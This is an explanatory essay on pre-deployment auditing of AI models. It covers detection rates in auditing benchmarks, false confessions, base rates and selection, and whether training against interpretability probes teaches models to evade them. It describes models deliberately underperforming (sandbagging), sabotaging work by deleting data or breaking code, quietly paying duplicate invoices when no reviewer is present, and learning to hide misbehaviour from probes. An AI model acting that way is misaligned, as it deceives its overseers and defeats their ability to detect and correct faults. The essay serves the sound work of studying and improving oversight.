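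An agent can also have the right evidence and still miss the planted behaviour. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Petri's reports on another model described its enthusiasm growing during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but agents classified it as sycophancy.

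Recognising signs of a planted behaviour is easier when you already know what it is than when you have to form the right hypothesis from a mass of irrelevant output, as an auditor does. Many interpretability results are closer to the easier task. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a single team tried to identify which of ten models were sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming. Sparse autoencoders and some probes looked promising, but only after the game, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. The paper doesn't treat this as strong evidence that the tools would have been enough to win the game, and it gives no detection rate because one team and ten models are too few.

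The relevant rate for a gate is therefore the success rate of the whole audit, including whoever interprets the readings. AuditBench may understate how often audits can succeed now, because its investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the best models of December 2026. A stronger agent would probably use its tools more fully and misread fewer clues, but it couldn't do much with a tool whose output contained no clue.

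### Models with nothing to find

An audit can also wrongly report a problem in a sound model, and AuditBench was not designed to measure how often this happens. A company auditing a new model does not know in advance whether there is a behaviour to find, but all 56 models in AuditBench have a planted one. The auditing agent's instructions state that there is a behaviour to find and that the agent should keep looking even when it is certain it has found it.

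In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found that an ordinary Llama 70B model often makes up a hidden goal, such as maximising user engagement or promoting its developer, when a prompt presses it to name one.

An AI judge counted 9% of the model's answers as confessions to AuditBench's "emotional bond" behaviour, in which a model secretly tries to make users attached to it, and 6.5% as confessions to self-promotion. After Prasanna and colleagues trained the model on answers from another model with nothing planted, both rates peaked at 16.5%, while the rates for the other 12 behaviours never rose above 1.5%. An auditor who could follow up would presumably dismiss many of these false confessions, but one who had only the answers might conclude that the model had a real fault.

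The introspection adapter also raises false alarms. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to two sandbagging models from the earlier game, 33.0% of the responses claimed some form of sandbagging. So did 15.8% of the responses from AuditBench models, which don't sandbag. The difference is useful because ten other methods had failed to identify these two models reliably. But a single claim is weak evidence, since the sandbagging models made such claims only about twice as often as the others.

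The most encouraging result for release decisions comes from an auditing game that included benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, and the researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to evaluate the results.

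The human auditor identified all five models correctly. He gave each of the three saboteurs a more than 97% chance of being one, and each of the two benign models a less than 50% chance. The automated tester's overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The tester had also recorded clear sabotage by the other two and usually flagged it in the individual transcripts, but averaging obscured this evidence. All five models misbehaved in minor ways more often than Anthropic's released models do, which raised the benign models' scores too. The auditor caught the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

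This audit used transcripts, not activations, so it provides little evidence about interpretability. The saboteurs had also not been trained to hide what they did, and some wrote in their reasoning that they meant to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues list subtle underperformance, concealment and awareness of being tested as the remaining harder cases.

### How realistic are planted behaviours?

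A company is concerned with dispositions that training produced by accident. Planted behaviours could be easier to find, because narrow training can leave traces. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the training method matters.

Researchers planted three harmless behaviours in two small open models: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each behaviour and adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behaviour would show it about equally often. If interpretability tools revealed the behaviour more easily in one of these models than in another, it was therefore unlikely to be because that model showed it more often. The researchers then tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a refinement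 of the logit lens on the resulting 61 models.

The training method strongly affected how well a tool worked, and a method that made one behaviour easy to read often didn't do the same for another. The most realistic method, which mixed the planted behaviour into the model's original training data instead of adding it in a separate stage afterwards, often produced the models that were hardest to read. Behaviours were generally much harder still to read when a clean model had picked them up by imitating the outputs of a planted-behaviour model. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that existing planted-behaviour models are doubtful stand-ins for models whose behaviours weren't planted. Their models had only about a billion weights each, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown.

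Narrow training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. According to *How to train your model organism* (2026), two models can show a behaviour equally often even though one has become much worse at ordinary conversation. An auditor might then be detecting the damage rather than the planted behaviour.

A planted behaviour may also be too weak to make a fair test. If a model hardly shows its planted behaviour, failing to find it is arguably not a mistake. To guard against this, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, selected seven AuditBench models built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, using criteria fixed in advance for how clearly each showed its behaviour compared with the original Qwen. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that all 56 of their main models, which are built on Llama,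 show their behaviours well above the normal rate.

Not all of these problems make planted behaviours easier to find. AuditBench's models were trained specifically not to confess, and an accidental fault might have no such protection. In the invoice case, someone might learn about B's habit just by asking B how it treats a batch that no one will review. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's measured benefit carries over to natural behaviours, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion. Audits could detect natural dispositions more or less often than planted ones, though the results on realistic training suggest lower rates for white-box tools.

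### No answer key for natural faults

To test auditors directly on natural dispositions, researchers would need models they could confidently label as having or lacking those dispositions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't have such examples for strategic deception. They judge several workarounds valuable but insufficient alone.

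Labelled transcripts of models at work can't reliably test whether a classifier finds intentional misconduct, because a single transcript doesn't establish intent. Suppose a transcript shows a model paying a duplicate invoice. The model might have misread a date, or it might have paid because no one was going to check. The transcript could be identical in both cases, so a person labelling it couldn't tell which had happened. The correct label depends on what the same model would do in other circumstances, for example if the prompt mentioned a reviewer.

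A few transcripts are clear because they include the model's stated reason, but they don't help much with testing how easily someone could fool the classifier. A tester trying to get B's payment past it would first delete B's statement that nobody is checking. The classifier might then fail to flag the transcript, but without that statement it is no longer clear that there was anything to flag. Monitors that check for a concrete harm don't have this problem, because if the tester sends money to the wrong account and the monitor raises no alarm, it has plainly failed.

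Missed cases are hard to count even when the labels are clear. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of a million real transcripts, and people read all 1,000 and find misconduct in 200. A fifth of the flags are therefore correct. If the classifier missed another 100 cases, it caught only two-thirds of the total. But a random sample of 1,000 of the 999,000 unflagged transcripts would contain none of those 100 cases about 90% of the time.

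Researchers can test a method on a few faults that nobody planted. AuditBench turned out to contain one. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted, and it found that many models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's reply too. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all of them from models trained with KTO, and the cause was a mistake in the training data. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The scan found this fault because it was common, so we can't tell from this result how many rare faults it missed.

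Kane and colleagues chose to test their method on natural behaviours. The method trains a copy of the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small, random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the tendency should need less change to show it openly.

Kane and colleagues first tried this on planted-behaviour models that closely resemble B. One of these models left out warnings about obvious dangers only when its instructions said that no one would review its responses. Ten ways of tricking such models into showing the planted behaviour brought it out equally often in models that had it and in sound ones. But when Kane and colleagues allowed 5% of the weights to change, the model with the planted behaviour came to show it more strongly than its sound counterpart in all five pairs.

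The next test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When training could change only 5% of the trainable weights, it achieved 64% of the effect of full training for the false claims about code and 0% for the other two behaviours.

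This is evidence about a natural disposition, but the labels have limits. Researchers knew about the false claims because someone had already observed them, and failing to find a prompt that triggers a behaviour doesn't show that the model lacks it. Kane and colleagues also had to name each behaviour before testing for it, and they haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

### Error rates for a gate

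AuditBench's best result, 59%, comes from one agent tested on a particular set of behaviours in one underlying model. The agent also had ten guesses and knew there was something to find. A developer therefore can't assume that its own audit would miss 41% of faulty models. If an audit used to decide on a release also produced ten guesses, someone would have to check each one before the company stopped the release.

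Repeating the audit may not solve the developer's problem, because a tool that can't bring out a behaviour will mostly miss it again. In AuditBench, chat alone reliably finds planted flattery but almost never finds planted criticism of AI regulation. Three runs would find the fault 93% of the time if each had an independent 59% chance of success, but AuditBench's results don't fit that assumption. Adding a different kind of tool therefore makes more sense than rerunning the same one.

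The results from games with sound models are too few to give precise rates. Audits caught all three saboteurs, but an audit that catches only 37% of such models would catch all three about one time in twenty. Audits also cleared both benign models, which is even weaker evidence, because an audit that wrongly accuses 78% of benign models would clear both about one time in twenty.

The experiments show that an audit can catch a model that openly sabotages work, if someone reads the worst transcripts. An auditor who can only chat with the model often misses faults that appear under a narrow condition, and the right tool can raise the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 15 in 16. White-box tools sometimes supply the missing clue, but on AuditBench an auditor who relied on them alone would have done worse than one who used good black-box tools. A model with no hidden goal will sometimes invent one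 when pressed to name it, so a confession alone doesn't prove a fault.

To measure the error rates of its own audit gate, a developer could use realistic training to plant the faults it fears in copies of its model, mix in sound copies, and have its usual auditors examine them all blind. Treutlein and colleagues did this with five models. To be 95% confident that the audit misses fewer than 5% of such faults, the developer would need it to catch 59 out of 59. The same confidence about false alarms would require 59 sound models with no false accusations. The models and faults would have to differ, because 59 audits of one model would mostly measure how hard that model is to audit. Automated auditors make a test of this size feasible, but the rates would still apply only to the kinds of fault the developer had thought to plant.

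## How much does passing an audit tell the developer?

To judge how far to trust a model that passes its audit, a developer needs to know the *base rate* as well as the audit's error rates. The base rate is how common the fault is among the candidates before the audit screens any out.

### Counting the models that pass

In March 2025, a researcher posted an example online that shows this with round numbers. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model (here, one with no disposition that the developer would reject), but only 10% of the ideas work. It also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer picks an idea at random, fully trains a model and applies the test. If the model fails, the developer discards it and tries another random idea.

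Out of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 10% would pass, which is also 90. A model that passes therefore has only a 50% chance of being aligned, although the test is right nine times out of ten. A failure is much more conclusive, since only 10 of the 820 models that fail are aligned. With 180 passes per 1,000 models, the developer has to train about 5.6 models on average to get one that passes.

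Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting, and it is simplest to use with odds:

odds of aligned after a pass = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

The part in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Here the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so the odds after a pass are even. Passing a second test of the same quality multiplies the odds by 9 again, to 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%. This calculation assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, and tests with a shared blind spot would add less. The developer also needs more models, about 11 for each one that passes, because only 90 of the 1,000 pass both tests.

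| Aligned before the audit | After a pass, ratio 2 | After a pass, ratio 9 | After a pass, ratio 81 (two independent tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 45% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 67% | 90% | 99% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

The top left figure is the example's pessimistic case. If only 1% of candidates are aligned and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes still has about a 98% chance of being misaligned.

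A ratio of 2 is close to what AuditBench's best detection rate, 59%, would imply. At that rate, 41% of faulty models would pass, so even if every sound model passed, the likelihood ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.41, or about 2.4. If a fifth of the invoice company's candidates are like model B, an audit of that quality would reduce their share from 20% of all candidates to about 9% of those that pass. Because the miss rate limits the ratio, even an audit that passes every sound model would have to miss at most 1% of the faulty ones to reach a ratio of 100.

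All of this assumes that the developer keeps the audit out of training, where a model might learn to pass without becoming aligned.

### Traits that come in degrees

Many dispositions are a matter of degree. Two models may both flatter their users, one of them rarely and the other all the time, and the developer wants the one that does it less. Animal breeders, who also select on indirect measurements, have a formula for this kind of choice. As Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, explains to students of genetics, the expected improvement is a product of three numbers:

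expected shift in the hidden trait = r × i × σ

Here r is the correlation between the reading and the trait, and σ is the trait's standard deviation among the candidates. The *selection intensity*, i, is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen candidates' mean reading exceeds the mean for all candidates. If the trait and the reading both follow a normal curve, models whose reading is one standard deviation above the mean have traits that average r standard deviations above the mean. The chosen models' readings average i standard deviations above the mean, so their traits average r × i standard deviations above it.

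If a developer keeps the top 10% of candidates by audit score, the selection intensity i is 1.755. If the audit score has a correlation of 0.3 with the trait, the chosen models are on average 0.53 standard deviations better than the full pool, and about 29% of them are still worse than the average candidate. With a correlation of 0.8, they are on average 1.40 standard deviations better, and fewer than 2% are worse than the average candidate.

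Training more candidates is a poor substitute for a better reading. Keeping the top 1% instead of the top 10% takes ten times as many candidates but raises i only to 2.665. To get a shift of 1.40 from the weaker reading, the developer would have to keep about one model in 250,000.

The chosen model's reading will also overstate how good the model is. If readings have a correlation of 0.3 with the models' true dispositions, the chosen models look 1.755 standard deviations better than average but are only 0.53 better. Something similar has happened on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbot answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. In the paper's simulations, testing 10 versions raised the top score by about 100 points, and experiments on the real site found an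 advantage even when the submitted models were identical. A developer that picks the run with the best reading should therefore measure that run again before quoting a result.

The formula also assumes a normal distribution, and it would fail if there were a cluster of harmful models that score well. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulated populations of models that carry many traits, where each trait has a score on an alignment test and a true value. Models with better scores left more copies in the next generation. When the traits followed a normal distribution, their final true value rose with the correlation between score and true value, but some harmful traits that scored well still took over the population at a correlation of 0.8.

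Eicher then drew the traits from three groups: a good one, a neutral one, and a harmful one that scored as well as the good one. When the harmful group supplied a tenth of the traits at the start, harmful traits with good scores made up about 32% of the traits the models carried by the end. Some of these came from the neutral group, and the simulation is very simple, but it shows how selection can favour a bad trait when the test doesn't distinguish it from a good one.

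### A few bits of selection

Choosing one of N finished runs supplies at most log₂N bits of selection, which is 3.3 bits for one of ten runs and 20 bits for one of a million. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves a tighter limit for choosing the best of n answers from a language model. The choice can shift the distribution of answers by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The same reasoning holds for independently trained models, and the limit for the best of ten is 2.0 bits.

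Training supplies far more information than passing an audit does. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts roughly one bit for each attempt that reinforcement learning grades as right or wrong. By that count, a small experiment with 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each supplied 320,000 bits, and the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied 5.3 million. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that pre-training supplies about 3 bits per token, over some ten trillion tokens for GPT-4.

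An audit at the end therefore only lets the developer choose among dispositions that training has already produced. If every run yields a model like B, the developer has no A to choose. This limit is also somewhat reassuring, because three bits are far too few to build a model that fools the audit. A deceptive model passes only if training happened to produce one.

These bit counts are upper limits, and Oxford Martin AIGI cautions that the value of a bit depends on what it is about. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) applies this point to reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model in as few as ten steps. Its speculative explanation is that most of the information in pre-training is about predicting words that have little to do with any particular task, while the few bits from reinforcement learning are all about success at the task. Selecting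 models by audit could benefit in the same way. In the March 2025 example, discarding the models that fail raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%, using only about 2.5 bits per model kept.

### Candidates that succeed or fail together

The example treats each new model as independent, with the same 10% chance. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the example, calls this very unrealistic. One developer's runs may differ only in a few settings, and even its more varied ideas come from the same people with the same understanding of the problem. Each failure is therefore evidence that the next model will be misaligned too.

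Auditing can lose most of its benefit if a developer's models tend to be aligned or misaligned together. Suppose there is a one in eight chance that the developer's whole approach is sound. If it is, 80% of its models are aligned, and otherwise none are, so the average is 10%. If the first model passes the audit, the probability that it is aligned is 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the probability that the second is aligned is only 23%. For a model that passes after two failures it is 8%, and after five it is 0.2%. A developer that keeps going until a model passes will always get a pass, but it will finish with an aligned model only 12% of the time.

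These numbers are extreme because they assume that no approach produces just a few good models. Testing helps more when some ideas work and others don't. In either case, the developer shouldn't treat a failure as bad luck and simply try again. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* recommends using failed runs to learn which training ideas to drop, and argues that this works better than plain resampling.

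Animal breeders face a version of this problem. *Selection Theory*, a set of lecture slides from the University of New England in Australia, describes 100 animals from ten families in which all siblings have the same estimated value. Choosing the best 10 animals then amounts to choosing the best of the ten families.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how alike sibling models are. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, they compared 150 small models made from 25 mixtures of training data. For most of the comparison, they took three existing pre-training runs per mixture and gave each the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. They measured how often about 3,200 attempts to get around refusals succeeded on each model. Two models from the same pre-training run had nearly the same weak points, with a correlation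 of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models from different pre-training runs on the same data.

For a developer choosing among runs, the overall failure rate matters more. The data mixture accounted for 49% of the variance in that rate, the pre-training run for 32% and the repeat of the safety training for 19%. The uncertainty ranges are wide (11% to 37% for the last figure), and each model had only a billion weights.

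Choosing the best of ten unrelated models, using an audit that has a correlation of 0.8 with the trait, shifts the trait by about 1.2 standard deviations. The shift is smaller for near-copies, if these shares are taken at face value. When the ten models differ only in the repeat of the safety training, 19% of the variance is left, so σ falls to √0.19, or 0.44, of its former size. That alone cuts the shift to about 0.5 of the original standard deviation. The audit's measurement error doesn't shrink with the differences between the models, so the correlation also falls, from 0.8 to about 0.5, which leaves a shift of roughly a third of a standard deviation. Repeating the pre-training too would raise it to about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

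Repeated training runs differ somewhat. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five copies of a small Llama model, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds, had harmfulness scores between 0.73 and 0.82. But the researchers also used random sampling to generate the answers, so part of that range is noise that selection can't use.

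Models from other developers may add less variety than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. This pattern makes it risky to assume that the best models from different companies would fail an audit independently, although wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are not dispositions.

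### The price of another candidate

The candidates that differ most are also the most expensive. Chang and colleagues stopped at a billion weights because they needed several full pre-training runs. They cite a project that pre-trained ten models with 7 billion weights each, and each run took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. Frontier models are far larger. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* describes a scenario in which runs cost $10 billion each and an organisation is willing to discard several before giving up on the approach.

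A company with a limited budget may end up with no model that passes the audit. With the example's 18% pass rate, a company that can afford three independent runs has a 55% chance that none of them passes, or 75% if it requires a pass on both tests. If none passes, it has to release nothing, release a model that failed, or find a reason to relax the test. Managers who have spent their whole budget will find the last two tempting.

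The company could save money by auditing earlier. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* suggests that discarding models partway through training is probably better than waiting until the end, since a weaker model may also be less able to get around the test. But an early audit would miss faults that appear later. The company could instead repeat only the last stages of training, but then it would be choosing among near-copies. An audit is useful even when there is only one candidate. In the example, a model that fails has an almost 99% chance of being misaligned, which is a good reason to hold it back whether or not a replacement exists.

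### Searching instead of resampling

In practice, when a model fails an audit, developers look for the cause, change the data or the scoring rule, and audit again. This is a sensible way to learn from failed runs, but it makes each new model depend on earlier audit results. The developer may gradually find a model that suits the peculiarities of the audit but is no better than the ones that failed.

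Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem for ordinary test sets. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) give the possible error from evaluating k models on n test examples. The error is on the order of √(log k / n) if the choice of models doesn't depend on the test, but can reach √(k/n) if each choice can depend on earlier results. For 100 models and 500 examples, the errors are about 0.10 and 0.45, leaving out constants. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the second guarantee as exponentially worse in the number of tries.

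In practice, reusing a test has done much less damage than the worst case allows. Researchers reused ImageNet, an image-recognition test, for almost a decade. When others built a new test set by the same procedure, scores dropped, but the models that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. Mania and colleagues attribute this partly to the similarity of the models. On average, two of the 66 models they examined were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Similarity among candidate systems therefore leaves a developer less to choose from, but it also means the audit loses reliability more slowly with repeated use.

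A developer would be rash to count on the same luck with audits. The ImageNet test has 50,000 images, while an audit may rest on a few dozen situations or a handful of internal readings, and the audited model, unlike an image classifier, may suspect that it is being tested. According to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), the only known safe approach used to be collecting a fresh test set whenever a choice depended on earlier results. The paper offers a "reusable holdout" instead, which limits how much an analyst can learn from the test data. A developer could similarly let its training team see only whether a model passed. It could also keep back a second audit, with different prompts and tools, and run it once on the model it intends to release.

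## Does selecting on internal signals make models evade them?

A developer that holds back a second audit does so in case models keep passing the first one after it has stopped detecting anything. Many people who work on AI safety expect this to happen to any interpretability method that developers use in training. An audit used only to accept or reject a model doesn't train that model, but its findings can still shape later models, so the risk depends on how those findings influence training.

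### The most forbidden technique

The best-known statement of this worry is Mowshowitz's March 2025 essay *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Mowshowitz argues that developers should train a model only on its outputs, never on the internal method that produces them or on anything revealed by inspecting that method. Developers rely on inspection to detect misbehavior, and if they train on what it reveals, the model learns to defeat it.

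The argument is hardest to answer when misbehaviour is rewarded. Suppose the invoice company penalises model B in training whenever a probe detects that B is checking for a reviewer. Paying an unreviewed duplicate still takes fewer steps, so the rest of the scoring rule still favours it. Training can reduce the penalty either by removing B's habit of checking or by changing how B represents the reviewer so that the probe misses it. The second change may be much smaller, and training tends to find small changes first. Either way, the probe stops firing, and the company can no longer use it to tell which change occurred.

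*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes this argument alongside one from 2022 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky wrote that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Byrnes considers both arguments entirely right for language models, unless interpretability one day becomes thorough enough to catch every bad thought.

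### Four kinds of pressure

Developers can use an internal reading in several ways, and the push towards hidden misbehaviour differs a great deal between them.

| What the developer does | What the reading changes | Push towards hidden misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Passes gradients through the probe | The model's activations, directly | Strong |
| Uses the probe's score as a reward | Which texts the model is likely to write | Weaker, and dependent on what else earns reward |
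| Discards finished models that fail | Which models go forward | None during any model's training |
| Revises the training recipe after each failure | The data and scoring rules of the next run | Slow, but it builds up over many rounds |

**Gradients through the probe.** The developer adds the probe's score to the quantity that training makes small:

loss = task loss + λ × sigmoid(w·h + b)

The training algorithm then computes how the score would change if each number in the activation h changed slightly. The score falls fastest when h moves in the direction −w. The two-number probe from earlier, with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, gave the activation (2, −1) a score of 0.82. Moving that activation to (1.1, −1.3) lowers the score to 0.5. A real activation has thousands of numbers, but the score depends on only one weighted sum of them, so training can shift that sum while leaving the rest of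 the activation, and the text the model writes, mostly unchanged.

**The score as a reward.** In reinforcement learning, each graded text changes the weights roughly in proportion to

(reward − average reward) × gradient of log p(text)

The reward enters the formula only as a number, without information about how the activations would have to change to lower the probe's score. Training therefore has no direct way to make the model write the same text with more innocent-looking activations. It can only make some texts more likely than others. But there is still indirect pressure to evade the probe. If the model happens on a way of deceiving that the probe doesn't detect, the reward will make it more common, and partial evasion can be a step towards full evasion. Byrnes describes this problem in a hypothetical brain-like learner, where the reward can't directly change the beliefs that the probe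 reads, and it also applies to language models.

The pressure to evade the probe depends partly on how much reward honest work earns. Suppose flagging a duplicate earns 0.8, paying it earns 1 because it is quicker, and the probe deducts 2 whenever it fires. If the probe fires on nine payments in ten, paying earns −0.8 on average, so flagging is better. But each payment the probe misses earns 1, more than flagging does. If those payments have something in common, training can teach the model to produce more of them. If flagging also earned 1, the missed payments would have no advantage. The company can therefore reduce the pressure by rewarding honest work as much as cheating, even with the same imperfect probe.

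**Discarding finished models.** If the company audits a model only after training, the audit doesn't affect how the weights develop. Some bad models pass, in the proportion that Bayes' rule gives, but discarding the ones that fail doesn't create more. Matt MacDermott devised the example with the 10% base rate to contrast this with penalising failure during training. According to the summary in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay from April 2026, he supposes that a misaligned model needs only a slight change of weights to pass the test. A penalty for failing would then probably produce that change and leave the developer with the original 10% chance of an aligned model, whereas rejecting the models that fail raises the chance to 50%.

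**Revising the recipe.** A team that changes the data or the scoring rule after each failed audit applies the same kind of pressure as the gradient did, but more slowly and with far less information each time. The effect depends on what the team changes. If the auditor finds the reviewer feature in B and the team adds correctly graded, unreviewed batches to the training data, it removes the reason for the habit. If the team instead tries one data mixture after another until the feature no longer appears, it will stop at the first mixture that removes either the habit or the auditor's ability to detect it, even if nobody intends to hide the habit. The company will probably reuse the successful recipe for its next model, including whatever helped this one pass.

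The team could guard against this by writing down why a change should remove the disposition before seeing how it affects the reading. It could also check the explanation with a different method. These precautions take little work, whereas a fault that has slipped past the same audit for five generations may be hard to find.

### Experiments in which the signal survived

Experiments have produced evasion under some training set-ups. In others, researchers trained on internal readings and could still detect the behaviour afterwards.

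The most elaborate example is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. The paper aimed to reduce hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact, by training Google's Gemma 3 12B on questions that call for long factual answers. One pair of probes finds the factual claims in an answer and estimates which are false. When a claim looks false, the model gets a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes grade the response, one for retractions and one for corrections, and the grade becomes part of the reward.

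During training, the grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text, not the trained model's own activations. The trained model can therefore improve its probe score only by changing what it writes. The reward also multiplies the probe's score by grades for legibility and for staying on topic, so a strange text that scores well on the probe receives little reward.

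With the probes running and the best of 32 attempted corrections chosen for each suspect claim, the trained model hallucinated 58% less than the original. Three effects add up to that figure:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves.
- 35 points came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

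Only the first effect bears on selecting dispositions, because it remains when the probes are switched off. The trained model made about 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so the effect didn't come from saying less. Most of the 58%, however, depends on keeping the probes in use.

The grading probes also kept working after training. When the researchers ran them on the trained model's own activations instead of the frozen copy's, the rates of successful corrections and retractions hardly changed, though this check used a single run. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an outside model, supplied the labels for the probes and also judged the final results, so a systematic error in its judgement could affect both. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the wanted behaviour was easier to learn in this case than evasion, and they accept that more training might change that. A model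 that doesn't know a fact can easily be honest by admitting uncertainty, but a model with a hidden goal may have no honest option that serves the goal as well as a dishonest one would.

Developers may want to do this anyway, partly because it costs less. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes, and the researchers estimate that it would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini and web search.

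Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two ways of training a one-billion-parameter Gemma model against probes that detect abusive language. In preference training, they sampled five answers to each prompt and trained the model to prefer the answer with the lowest toxicity score over the one with the highest. The scores came from probes or, for comparison, from a classifier that reads only text. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate toxic comments while penalizing it for high probe scores, with gradients passing through the probe. They then tested probes held out of training and new probes fitted to the trained model.

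| Training | Toxic answers | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | 87% | 77% |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 94% | 93% |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 99% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 96% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 95% | 97% |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 94% | 96% |

The original model gave toxic answers about 23% of the time, so preference training reduced toxicity and fine-tuning on toxic comments increased it. Preference training with probes kept the behaviour easy to detect. Fine-tuning through the probe slightly reduced that probe's AUROC, to 94% compared with 97% without the penalty, but a newly trained probe recovered the difference. Wehner and Fritz think preference training preserves the signal because the model has to distinguish the better answer from the worse one, while gradients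 through a probe let the model evade that probe directly.

The results fit that explanation but don't establish it, since each row is one noisy run. The largest loss of detectability occurred in the first row, where the researchers used no probe in training. They also couldn't tell whether the preference-trained model had stopped generating toxic content internally or still did so while writing politely, which an audit for dispositions would need to determine.

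*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) reports a more direct test of the strongest pressure, in which researchers passed gradients through probes for harmfulness and dishonesty, with no other alignment signal. When they kept the harmfulness probe fixed, the penalty fell to zero while the models went on complying with harmful requests, as Mowshowitz had predicted. Harmful compliance fell substantially when they refitted the probe after each update to the model. Training Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes refitted in this way raised its score on an honesty test from 0.47 to as much as 0.75, with no loss of general ability.

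Probes fitted from scratch on the finished models still worked, with an AUROC of 85% to 90% for harmfulness and 98% to 99% for dishonesty, close to the figures for the original models. Training against a refitted probe therefore didn't remove the signal altogether, contrary to a common guess. But the final probes were tested on held-out examples from the same labelled collections as their training data, so the result shows only that the trained model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text, not that a probe would detect the model's own remaining misbehaviour.

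The training also had odd side effects. When asked how to make a bomb, one model explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. At the chosen checkpoints, at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts were explicit refusals, and many responses, especially from one of the two models, were broken text. A probe can penalise a bad state without specifying a good answer, so a developer who trains with a probe still has to check what the model does instead. The honesty training didn't have this problem, and the answers stayed coherent.

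### Readings that drift without any pressure

A probe can stop working even if nobody has trained the model against it. Ordinary training changes the model's representations, and a probe fitted to the old ones may then read the wrong combination of activations.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusals to two open models, froze the probes, and then updated the models in twelve ordinary ways. Storing the weights at lower precision, which companies do to save money, lowered AUROC by five points or more in only about 2% of cases. Light fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, and in about 14% it left the probe with an AUROC below 70%, which Duan counts as unusable.

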